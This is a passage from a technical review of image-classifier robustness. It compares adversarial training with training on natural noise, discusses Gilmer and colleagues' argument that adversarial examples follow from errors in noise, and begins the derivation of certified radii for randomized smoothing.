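- **Non-overlap.** If training on one perturbation also protects against another, only one of them stays. Otherwise the same robustness would count twice in the average.

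To check whether the corruptions overlapped, the researchers trained separate networks on Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise. The standard network had robustness scores (perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy) of 0.79 to 0.87 on the three noises, while each noise-trained network scored at least 0.96 on the two noises it had never seen. Networks trained on one of four kinds of blur likewise scored at least 0.89 on the blurs they had never seen. The researchers therefore kept only Gaussian noise and defocus blur and dropped the other five corruptions.

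Nine of the ten remaining perturbations vary in strength (a vertical flip does not). Their settings ranged from the point where the standard network's accuracy began to fall to the point where the image became visually disturbing to people. The upper limit is a matter of judgement, and it affects every score.

### Training on natural noise did not stop attacks

The network trained on all ten perturbations averaged 0.97 on them, against 0.85 for the standard network. Since a network is expected to do well on perturbations it was trained on, Laugros and colleagues also trained networks on nine of the ten and tested each on the one left out. The gains were small, with scores rising from 0.81 to 0.83 on unseen Gaussian noise and from 0.94 to 0.97 on unseen brightness changes. They took these gains as evidence that the network trained on all ten was more robust to natural noise in general.

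The network trained on natural noise was no more robust to attacks than the standard network. Both scored 0.02 under white-box FGSM, and under white-box PGD it scored 0.01 against the standard network's 0.00. These figures alone are weak evidence, because an attack that reduces both scores to nearly zero could hide a modest improvement. The black-box results, which used perturbations computed on a different network, are more convincing because the standard network's scores of 0.68 (FGSM) and 0.73 (PGD) left plenty of room for improvement. The network trained on natural noise scored 0.67 and 0.73, while adversarially trained networks scored at least 0.93 on the same attacks.

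### Adversarial training helped with some noise and hurt with other noise

In the other direction, Laugros and colleagues trained one network on FGSM attacks, one on PGD attacks, and two on versions of these attacks that push an image towards the class the network considers least likely. All four averaged 0.84 or 0.85 on the ten natural perturbations, compared with 0.85 for the standard network. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

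The scores on individual perturbations look very different from the average.

| Perturbation | Standard | PGD-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Interference artefacts | 0.81 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Defocus blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | +0.16 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Colour shift | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
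| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

An unchanged mean is not an absence of effect. The gains add up to 0.38 and the losses to 0.34, so they nearly cancel. Each figure comes from a single network, and differences of 0.01 to 0.03 could be chance. The overall pattern is hard to put down to chance, though, because it recurs in all four adversarially trained networks. In every one of them, robustness to Gaussian noise, artefacts and blur rose, while robustness to changes in contrast, brightness, colour, position and angle fell. (Other researchers explain this split by whether a perturbation disturbs fine detail or broad areas of the image.)

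PGD training prepared the network for Gaussian noise much better than training on the nine other natural perturbations did. The PGD-trained network had never seen Gaussian noise but scored 0.95 on it, close to the 0.96 of the network that had trained on it. Training on the nine other perturbations produced a score of only 0.83.

### Whether "independent" follows

The same team later supplied a way to check. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned the non-overlap rule into a formula. Train network $m_1$ on perturbation $c_1$ and network $m_2$ on perturbation $c_2$, and write $R^{m}_{c}$ for the robustness score of network $m$ on perturbation $c$. The overlap is

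$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other perturbation with the benefit of training on the tested one. A score of 1 means complete overlap, and 0 is supposed to mean no correlation.

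The formula was meant for pairs of natural perturbations, but the 2019 figures are enough to calculate a rough version for white-box PGD. This version has to use the network trained on all ten perturbations in place of networks trained on each one separately.

| Natural perturbation | Benefit of PGD training, as a share of direct training | Benefit against PGD of training on natural noise, as a share of direct training | Overlap |
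|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Defocus blur | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Loss of contrast | −1.09 | 0.02 | 0 |

For the mean, the overlap is practically zero, which is consistent with independence. For Gaussian noise and blur, it is about one half, because transfer is nearly complete in one direction and nearly absent in the other. For loss of contrast, adversarial training harmed performance slightly more than direct training improved it, but the formula gives zero because it sets negative values to zero and so doesn't distinguish harm from no effect.

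The data therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Training on natural noise gave no measurable protection against attacks of this size. Adversarial training substantially changed robustness to natural noise, raising it for some perturbations and lowering it for others, but these changes cancelled out in an equally weighted average of the ten perturbations. That average would probably have risen if the five discarded noises and blurs had been included.

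Another reason to be careful with the average is that the robustness score hides clean accuracy. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) point out in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* that an untrained network guessing at random would score a perfect 1 on any corruption. In that paper, FGSM training lowered clean accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 73.3% to 65.8%. The 2019 paper does not give clean accuracy for its adversarially trained networks. If the PGD-trained network lost the same proportion, its clean accuracy would have fallen from 83% to about 75%, and its average accuracy on the ten perturbations from 71% to 63%, while its robustness score stayed at 0.85. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise would still have risen from 67% to 71%.

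In their 2020 experiments, Laugros and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same split. They used a variant of adversarial training in which the label also gives some weight to the class that the attack aims for. This raised the robustness score from 0.41 to 0.56 on motion blur and from 0.80 to 0.97 on JPEG compression, but cut it from 0.48 to 0.15 on fog. They then combined it with Mixup, a method that trains on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup alone helped with fog and contrast but hurt with JPEG compression and pixelation, so each method made up for the other's weaknesses. The combined network beat the standard one on all 19 natural corruptions and all five attacks tested, with no loss of clean accuracy, although its score under white-box PGD was only 0.08.

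### A comparison at equal damage

In the 2019 experiments, white-box attacks eliminated nearly all of the standard network's accuracy, while natural noise reduced it by about 15%. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, considered such comparisons unfair. They adjusted each perturbation until it lowered a standard network's accuracy by ten percentage points. The perturbations were an $\ell_\infty$ attack with ten gradient steps and six natural ones: elastic deformation, occlusion, Gaussian noise, a wave-like distortion, a change in colour saturation, and Gaussian blur. They ran 320 experiments using ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and four datasets with finer categories, such as 200 kinds of bird or 196 kinds of car.

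Their results contradict those of Laugros and colleagues in both directions. Adversarial training made the networks worse on natural perturbations, and in the worst cases, such as occlusion on the bird photographs, it doubled the ten-point loss. Training on natural perturbations helped against the attack, recovering the full ten points on birds and cars and reducing the loss to two or three points on two other datasets.

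Gulshad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their calibration, which is plausible for the second result. An attack that lowers an undefended network's accuracy by only ten points is tiny. In a follow-up, *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) report a mean squared change to CIFAR-10 images of 0.02 for the attack and 11.79 for Gaussian noise that does equal damage. The noise was therefore about 24 times as large in L2 norm as the adversarial perturbation, the same order of magnitude as $\sqrt{d}$, or 55. Training on natural noise may well move the decision boundary far enough to defeat an attack this small and still leave the network vulnerable at the budgets that Laugros and colleagues used.

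The attack may have been even weaker. Gulshad and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed it for each retrained network. If they reused perturbations computed against the standard network, the retrained networks faced only a black-box attack. This seems likely because, in the follow-up, a CIFAR-10 network trained on four natural perturbations lost only a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy under the attack, but more than six points under the wave distortion.

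Calibration is a less convincing explanation for the harm from adversarial training, because the two teams also measured robustness differently. Gulshad and colleagues subtract a network's accuracy on perturbed images from the standard network's clean accuracy. Any clean accuracy lost through adversarial training therefore counts as lost robustness to natural noise, and adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of their five datasets. For example, one PGD-trained network's clean accuracy falls from 83% to 75%. By this measure, its average loss on natural noise grows from 12 points to 20, even though its robustness score has not changed.

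The harm also depends on the dataset. In the follow-up, adversarial training again reduced robustness on the four datasets with fine categories, and on two of them the loss from waves and Gaussian noise almost tripled. But it helped against occlusion and Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which both sort photographs into ten broad classes, and on STL-10 it also helped against elastic deformation and waves. The five super-classes of Laugros and colleagues are broad too, which may be why adversarial training helped so much with Gaussian noise in their experiments. Telling 200 kinds of bird apart probably depends more on small details, many of which adversarial training teaches a network to ignore.

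### The explanation from robust features

Laugros and colleagues give two reasons for the independence they report. The first is that an adversarial perturbation is small, additive and fitted to one image and one network, whereas natural noise doesn't adapt to the network, can be severe and isn't always additive.

The second reason comes from work by Ilyas and colleagues on what networks learn from images. A robust feature is a pattern that an adversarial perturbation cannot alter. A non-robust feature helps predict the class, but a tiny perturbation can alter or reverse it. Ordinary networks use both kinds, while adversarially trained networks rely on the robust ones. Laugros and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why robustness to attacks is unrelated to robustness to natural noise.

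They did not examine which features their own networks used, which leaves a gap in the argument. *Discussion and Author Responses*, which replies to comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, cautions that data can contain useful non-robust features without every model learning them.

Even if the account of features is right, it doesn't imply that adversarial robustness and natural-noise robustness are independent. A network that stops relying on fragile patterns should do better when noise destroys those patterns, and worse when noise damages the patterns it still relies on. The account therefore predicts gains on some kinds of noise and losses on others, which matches the individual scores.

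In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) define a feature's robustness separately for each corruption, as the size of the change in the feature divided by the size of the change in the image. To test whether stable features matter, they kept either the more stable or the less stable half of the features in the first stage of a trained ResNet-18, set the rest to zero, and fitted a new final layer on clean images. The network consistently lost less accuracy on corrupted images with the more stable half, across 15 types of corruption. Yang and colleagues warn that findings about features under attack may not carry over to natural corruptions, which change the structure of the whole image.

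*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival account, based on how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary images, but an attacker can make many small effects add up, much as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to represent 100 features with 20 units, and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary network had twice the average interference of the robust one. If adversarial training also lowers average interference in real classifiers, it should help against some random disturbances as well as attacks, which would be a form of synergy.

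### Narrowing a network without changing its robustness

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mechanism in vision transformers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Just before classification, they forced all information about a CIFAR-10 image through a bottleneck of ten, five, three or two numbers. A narrower bottleneck makes the ten classes overlap more. (This experiment was mentioned earlier, from the paper's 2025 version, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.)

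A narrow bottleneck might simply make a network worse, and so more fragile in every way. To check this, Stevinson and colleagues compared accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with accuracy under a PGD attack of 2/255, averaging the results over five networks trained at each width.

| Bottleneck width | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
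| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

Because only corruption accuracy fell steeply with clean accuracy, Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not a general effect of reduced capacity.

The experiment is weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Dividing the CIFAR-10-C figures by clean accuracy gives a robustness score between 0.85 and 0.87 at every width, so by that measure corruption robustness hardly changed either. Accuracy under attack did fall by 2.3 points, about three times the typical spread between repeated runs, and the four widths rank in the same order in all three columns. None of the networks had adversarial training, so the comparison cannot show whether gaining one kind of robustness brings the other.

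## The argument that adversarial examples follow from errors in noise

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the mistakes a classifier makes in random noise and the mistakes an attacker finds close to a clean image belong to the same error set, at different distances from the image. They say that if a classifier gets even 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong, we should expect an error very near the image itself, and adversarial examples need no special explanation. They support this with measurements on clean images and a theorem that covers only noisy ones, though people often assume it covers both.

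### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose the error set $E$ is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and $x_0$ is a correctly classified image at distance $d = d(x_0,E)$ from it. Let $w$ be the unit vector pointing from $x_0$ straight at the boundary. If Gaussian noise $r$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel value, the noisy image is an error exactly when the noise moves it at least $d$ along $w$, that is, when $w \cdot r \ge d$.

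The quantity $w \cdot r$ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian amounts, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ as well. The error rate $\mu$ in noise is therefore

$$\mu = P[\,w \cdot r \ge d\,] = \Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives the formula at the centre of the paper:

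$$d(x_0,E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The paper's example uses an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically move a point by only 0.17, less than the distance to the error.

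The next table applies the formula to other error rates, again with $\sigma = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |

The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate in noise falls. For the nearest error to be more than 0.5 away, the usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, a classifier with a flat boundary could misclassify only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. Two networks with nearly perfect accuracy in noise can therefore differ a lot under attack, and an ordinary accuracy score won't show the difference. The paper gives a more extreme case for ImageNet, where at $\sigma = 0.6$ the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. A change of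 that length is still almost invisible in an ImageNet-sized photograph.

### The $\sqrt{d}$ law in other notation

Dividing the typical noise length, $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, by the distance to the nearest error gives (with $n$ for the $d$ of the $\sqrt{d}$ law)

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{n}}{d(x_0,E)} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)},$$

which is $\sqrt{n}/2.33$ at a 1% error rate and exactly $\sqrt{n}$ at an error rate of about 16%. This is the law of Fawzi and colleagues with the error rate written in. At a 1.5% error rate it gives $0.46\sqrt{n}$, close to the $0.51\sqrt{n}$ that Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi found to work for VGG-19.

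Both sides of the debate can cite the same geometry. When the decision boundary is flat, noise must be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to cause errors, but if noise does cause some errors, an adversarial example must be close by.

Sutton and colleagues also assume a flat boundary when they warn against random tests, but they hold the total length of the noise fixed as images get larger. Gilmer and colleagues fix $\sigma$, the strength of the noise in each pixel value, so the error rate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Fixing $\sigma$ seems the better choice for natural noise, because camera grain has a certain strength per pixel.

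### How closely networks match a flat boundary

A neural network's decision boundary isn't flat, so the formula is only a prediction. Gilmer and colleagues tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks (one trained normally, one with Gaussian augmentation and one adversarially) and on two ImageNet Inception v3 networks, one trained with Gaussian augmentation and one without. They didn't test an adversarially trained ImageNet network because no robust one was publicly available. For each test image, they found the $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a PGD attack to search for the nearest error.

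Most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. On average, Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to errors, but Gaussian augmentation had the larger effect on the noise and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance.

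The match may be less close than it appears. Each plotted point is a median over 50 images, which hides much of the variation among them, and the attack searched only within distance 1. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the plotted ones.

The formula stays roughly accurate even when the boundary isn't a single plane, which may be why it works as well as it does. Paiton and colleagues, for instance, found nearby errors in 50 separate directions around an image. Suppose 50 flat boundaries, at right angles to one another and equally far from the image, together cause errors in 1% of noisy copies. Each one then accounts for about 0.02%, which puts it at $3.5\sigma$, whereas a single boundary causing all the errors would lie at $2.3\sigma$. The nearest error is therefore only about 50% farther away than the formula predicts. The adversarially trained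 network departed from the formula in the same direction, with errors farther away than predicted.

For a more direct view, Gilmer and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of image space through a clean image, an error found with random noise and an error found with PGD. In their main examples, both errors lie in one connected region whose edge looks nearly straight. In the slice, the PGD error differs from other points in the region only in being closer to the clean image. The table compares the distances for three slices.

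| Slice | $\sigma$ | Noisy copies that go wrong | Distance from the formula | Distance of the PGD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, misread as "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, a further example | 0.05 | about 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet, misread as "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 0.189 |

(For the frog, the paper prints a prediction of 0.081, but that fits an error rate of 2.1%, not the stated 0.21%.)

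For the second image, they also averaged a large number of noise errors. A single error is about 2.8 from the clean image, but the average was only 0.33 from it because most of the noise cancelled out. The network still misclassified this average, so the noise errors must share a direction, as they would if they all lay beyond one nearly flat boundary.

Other slices fit less well. In one, the PGD error and the noise error belong to different classes. The ImageNet picture, a panda, is a harder case. An attack that could aim for any class found the label "indri" (a kind of lemur) at distance 0.024, a tenth of the distance to the poodle prediction. If that boundary were flat and wide, the network would label about 38% of copies with noise at $\sigma = 0.08$ as indris. Either the network did very badly on noisy copies of this image, or the nearest error was in a region too narrow for noise to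 hit often. The straight edges in the main examples don't rule out such regions elsewhere.

### A theorem about noisy images

The second part of the argument makes no assumption about the decision boundary. It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson proved first and Borell proved independently, according to *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012). In the oldest isoperimetric problem, the circle is the shape that encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that a random Gaussian draw lands in a set. Among sets with the same probability, half-spaces have the least boundary.

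To apply it here, let $q$ be the distribution of noisy copies of $x_0$, and let $\mu$ be the share of them that the classifier gets wrong. Then for any distance $\epsilon$,

$$P_{x \sim q}\,[\,d(x,E) \le \epsilon\,] \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \epsilon/\sigma\big).$$

The left side is the share of noisy images that have an error within $\epsilon$. Setting it to one half shows that, if $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality when $E$ is a half-space.

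The bound has the same right-hand side as the formula for clean images, but it holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. With a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% lie within 0.5. Noisy images can therefore be robust to attack only if the error rate in noise is almost zero.

However, the theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. The clean image is at the centre of the noise, and in high dimensions almost no noisy copies land near the centre. Suppose a classifier got everything right within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and everything wrong beyond that. At $\sigma = 0.1$, it would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies, and a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. Yet the nearest error to the clean image would be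 5.71 away, about 25 times the half-space prediction. The theorem allows such a classifier, although no real network looks like this. The claim about clean images, which attackers usually start from, therefore depends on the measurements in the previous part.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish the two claims. They call robustness around noisy images an "alternate notion", and they write in their conclusion that errors in noise logically imply small adversarial perturbations "of noisy images". They ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to measure the median distance for their five networks, and found it close to the theoretical maximum. On CIFAR-10, they attribute the adversarially trained network's gains mainly to its lower error rate in Gaussian noise. Since PGD overestimates distances, the networks may fall further short of the maximum than the plots show.

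An earlier paper led by Gilmer, *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), proved a similar result for artificial data on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. The test error alone limits the average distance to the nearest error, and this distance is greatest when the errors form a cap, the piece of the sphere that a flat cut removes. For the three networks in that study, the average distance was nearly as large as their error rates allowed. Photographs don't come from such a simple distribution, so Gilmer and colleagues turned to noise around a single image, where the distribution is known exactly. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) later extended the Gaussian inequality to noise of unequal strength in different directions and to $p$-norms with $p \ge 2$. It used half-spaces to estimate how robust any classifier with a given error rate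 could be on real datasets.

### What the argument predicts about training and defences

If the half-space picture is right, moving the boundary away from clean images should reduce errors in noise, and training on noise should make attacks harder. Gilmer and colleagues found both effects. Adversarial training did very well against noise corruptions, and Gaussian augmentation moderately improved robustness to attacks, though less than adversarial training did. (Both methods helped with many other corruptions but hurt with fog and contrast.)

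Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on clean photographs but reduces its mistakes on noisy ones. This is consistent with the argument that adversarial examples come from test errors, because the relevant errors in that argument are those in noise.

The formula also suggests why Gaussian augmentation helps only moderately. Training on noise doesn't eliminate errors in noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained at $\sigma = 0.15$ classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The errors are also spread across many images. For a network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of test images had a noise error rate of at least one in a thousand. The half-space formula puts an error within 0.31 of each of those images, well below the usual budget of 0.5.

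The most practical result is a way to detect defences that only appear to work. Many published defences blocked attacks by making the gradient useless to the attacker, a fault known as vanishing gradients, without removing the errors. Other researchers had already exposed some of these. Gilmer and colleagues tested several of these defences, including JPEG compression, coarser colour values, denoising, and random resizing and padding, on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise. None improved accuracy in noise, whereas training a network on noise did. The test doesn't use the gradient, so hiding the gradient can't improve the result. In the abstract of the published version, Gilmer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence measure error in noise, which takes little computation.

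Failing this test suggests that a defence is weak but doesn't prove it, since the paper includes a sound defence that fails. A weak defence can also pass, as Gaussian augmentation does.

### A network that resists attacks but fails in noise

Gilmer and colleagues compared an ordinary network with the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel value.

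| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise on 20% of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise limited to the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random bending of the image | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Adversarial training made the network less accurate on all three kinds of noise and helped only with bending. On pepper noise, which blacks out random pixels, the adversarially trained network was a third as accurate as the ordinary one.

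The explanation is that MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can first round every pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold at 0.5, say. An attacker who may change each value by up to 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 or lower a white one only to 0.7, and rounding undoes both changes. Earlier researchers had noticed that rounding makes a network robust to small $\ell_\infty$ changes, and Gilmer and colleagues report that this network appears to use it.

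Rounding helps much less against noise. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the noise pushes each pixel across a threshold of 0.5 about 5% of the time, which would flip about 37 of the 784 pixels. Pepper noise changes a white pixel from 1 to 0, so rounding doesn't help at all.

A single flat boundary can't produce this combination. A linear classifier adds up small changes over all the pixels, so an attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.3 in the worst direction does far more damage than Gaussian noise of the same total length. If the classifier withstands that attack on some image, noise at $\sigma = 0.3$ pushes the image across the flat boundary at most 16% of the time, and almost never if the classifier relies on many pixels. Thresholding replaces the flat boundary with a box-shaped one, because shifts below the threshold have no effect no matter how many pixels they change, while a large shift in a few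 pixels has its full effect.

This case shows that adversarial robustness doesn't always bring robustness to noise, even Gaussian noise. It is probably rare for photographs, because their pixel values spread over the whole range and rounding them to black or white would destroy much of the picture. But it does mean that the link between the two kinds of robustness depends on the shape of the decision boundary, and that a method tuned to one norm can break that link.

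### Nearly unlimited data and adversarial errors almost everywhere

With real photographs, we can't tell whether a network makes errors near an image because the image is hard. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem with an artificial task. Their program draws a curve from a list of hidden numbers, and the network has to classify whether the curve crosses itself. The program can compute the right answer for any curve, so they could generate unlimited correctly labelled data. They could also change the hidden numbers until the right answer flipped, to estimate how close a curve is to the true boundary and therefore how hard it is to classify.

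They trained ResNet-34 on 66 million such images of 60 by 60 pixels, and it reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. Its ordinary mistakes were reasonable because they were mostly on curves near the true boundary. 53% of the misclassified curves lay within the smallest distance measured from that boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. A pixel attack of $\ell_2$ length 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. These errors were not reasonable, because the curves the attack succeeded on were no closer to the true boundary than curves in general.

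This result counts against a loose version of Gilmer and colleagues' thesis, that adversarial examples follow from ordinary test errors. The network made few test errors, and their locations could not explain why nearly every image had adversarial errors around it. Kindermans and Staats attribute the adversarial errors to the data manifold, the set of images that the drawing program can produce. The network has learned the right answers on the manifold, but its training doesn't determine its answers just off it. When they attacked the hidden numbers instead of the pixels, so that every attacked image was still a genuine drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8%.

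They then inflated the manifold by adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ to the training images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary, on curves that people also find difficult.

That supports the thesis when it is properly stated as a claim about errors in noise. Noisy images lie off the manifold, and once the network had learned to classify them, most of the nearby errors disappeared. The two accounts are compatible because the half-space formula shows how close an error must be if the network errs in noise, and the manifold account explains why it makes those errors.

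The improvement is far bigger than the moderate one on CIFAR-10. Kindermans and Staats point to the huge supply of clean data. This must matter, since photograph collections are smaller and their labels are sometimes ambiguous. The size of the attack probably matters too. An attack of length 0.15 is only 1.9 times the standard deviation of noise of strength 0.08, and by the half-space formula a network withstands it if it misclassifies fewer than 3% of noisy copies. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is 5 times the standard deviation of noise of strength 0.1, so withstanding it requires the one-in-3.5-million error rate calculated above.

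Results on larger images support the same conclusion. At 120 by 120 pixels, a network trained on noise kept 96.50% accuracy under an attack of length 0.15. An attack as strong per pixel as the one on the smaller images has length 0.30, and it reduced accuracy to 88.52%, lower than for the smaller images. Kindermans and Staats don't expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the space around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, and filling it takes more and more data.

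### Later tests of the prediction

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses the flat-boundary idea in the opposite direction, to predict a network's error rate in noise from its boundaries near an image. For two classes, the formula is again $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$. With more classes, noise can carry an image across several boundaries at once, so adding the probabilities of crossing each boundary would count some errors more than once. The paper avoids this by using a multivariate normal distribution that accounts for the angles between the boundaries.

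They compared the predictions with a direct count over 10,000 noisy copies of each image. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the predictions were accurate in weak noise and got worse as $\sigma$ grew, as one would expect if the boundary is nearly flat close to an image and bends farther out. Averaging the network's outputs over some noise before fitting the flat boundaries reduced the error. The predictions also stayed accurate up to larger $\sigma$ for networks that Han and colleagues had trained to be more robust by penalizing large gradients. The half-space assumption therefore seems sound close to an image, and more so for robust networks than for ordinary ones. But the study did not use an attack to search for the nearest error, so it tests the flatness of the boundary and not the full link to adversarial examples.

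*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the predictions about training much more widely. It compared 13 training methods across 229 networks, seven datasets and ten network designs, including vision transformers. It measured accuracy under attack and the probability of a correct answer under random perturbations close to the image. Adversarial training generally improved both. In most cases it even beat the methods designed for random perturbations, although those methods kept higher clean accuracy. Training on random perturbations did not produce adversarial robustness.

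The half-space picture predicts that one-way result when the training noise is weak. For example, uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value has a standard deviation of about 0.018. An error at $\ell_2$ distance 0.5 is about 28 standard deviations away, so training would almost never include that error and would provide no signal to move the boundary. Gilmer and colleagues trained on noise of up to $\sigma = 0.4$, more than twenty times as strong, and also got only a moderate gain.

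## Using noise to certify adversarial robustness

Gaussian augmentation makes a network somewhat harder to attack, but it gives no guarantee. Li and colleagues obtained a guarantee by adding noise when the network is in use as well as during training. Their system classifies many noisy copies of each image and returns the most frequent answer, a procedure now called randomized smoothing. Finding a single misclassified point near the image is not enough to change that answer, because an attacker has to change the most frequent result across the noisy copies.

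### From vote counts to a radius

The method needs an image $x$, a noise strength $\sigma$ and a classifier $f$ of any design, called the base classifier. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel value, records the answer of $f$, and repeats this $n$ times. Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the shares of the most frequent and second most frequent answers. The certified radius is

$$L = \sup_{\alpha>1}\left(-\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha}\log\Big(1-p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}+2\big(\tfrac12(p_{(1)}^{1-\alpha}+p_{(2)}^{1-\alpha})\big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\Big)\right)^{1/2}.$$

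No perturbation of $\ell_2$ length below $L$ can change the most frequent answer. The formula depends on the network only through the two shares, so it works for networks of any size.

The proof compares two distributions of answers: $P$, for noisy copies of the original image, and $Q$, for noisy copies of the attacked one. It measures the difference between them with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$,

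$$D_\alpha(Q\|P) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)^\alpha.$$

This is zero when the distributions are equal, and it grows as $Q$ gives more weight to answers that are rare under $P$. Every order above 1 yields a valid radius, so the method uses the largest radius.

First, Li and colleagues work out how far the answers have to move before the top class changes. They find that the closest distribution to $P$ in which the leading class is no longer ahead is one where the top two classes tie. Its divergence from $P$ is minus the logarithm in the formula above.

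Next, they bound how much an attacker can change the distribution of predictions. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the Gaussian distribution of noisy inputs, and the divergence between the original and shifted distributions is $\alpha\|\delta\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Classifying the inputs cannot add information, so the distributions of predictions diverge by at most this amount. If it is less than the divergence needed for another class to tie with the top class, the top class stays the same.

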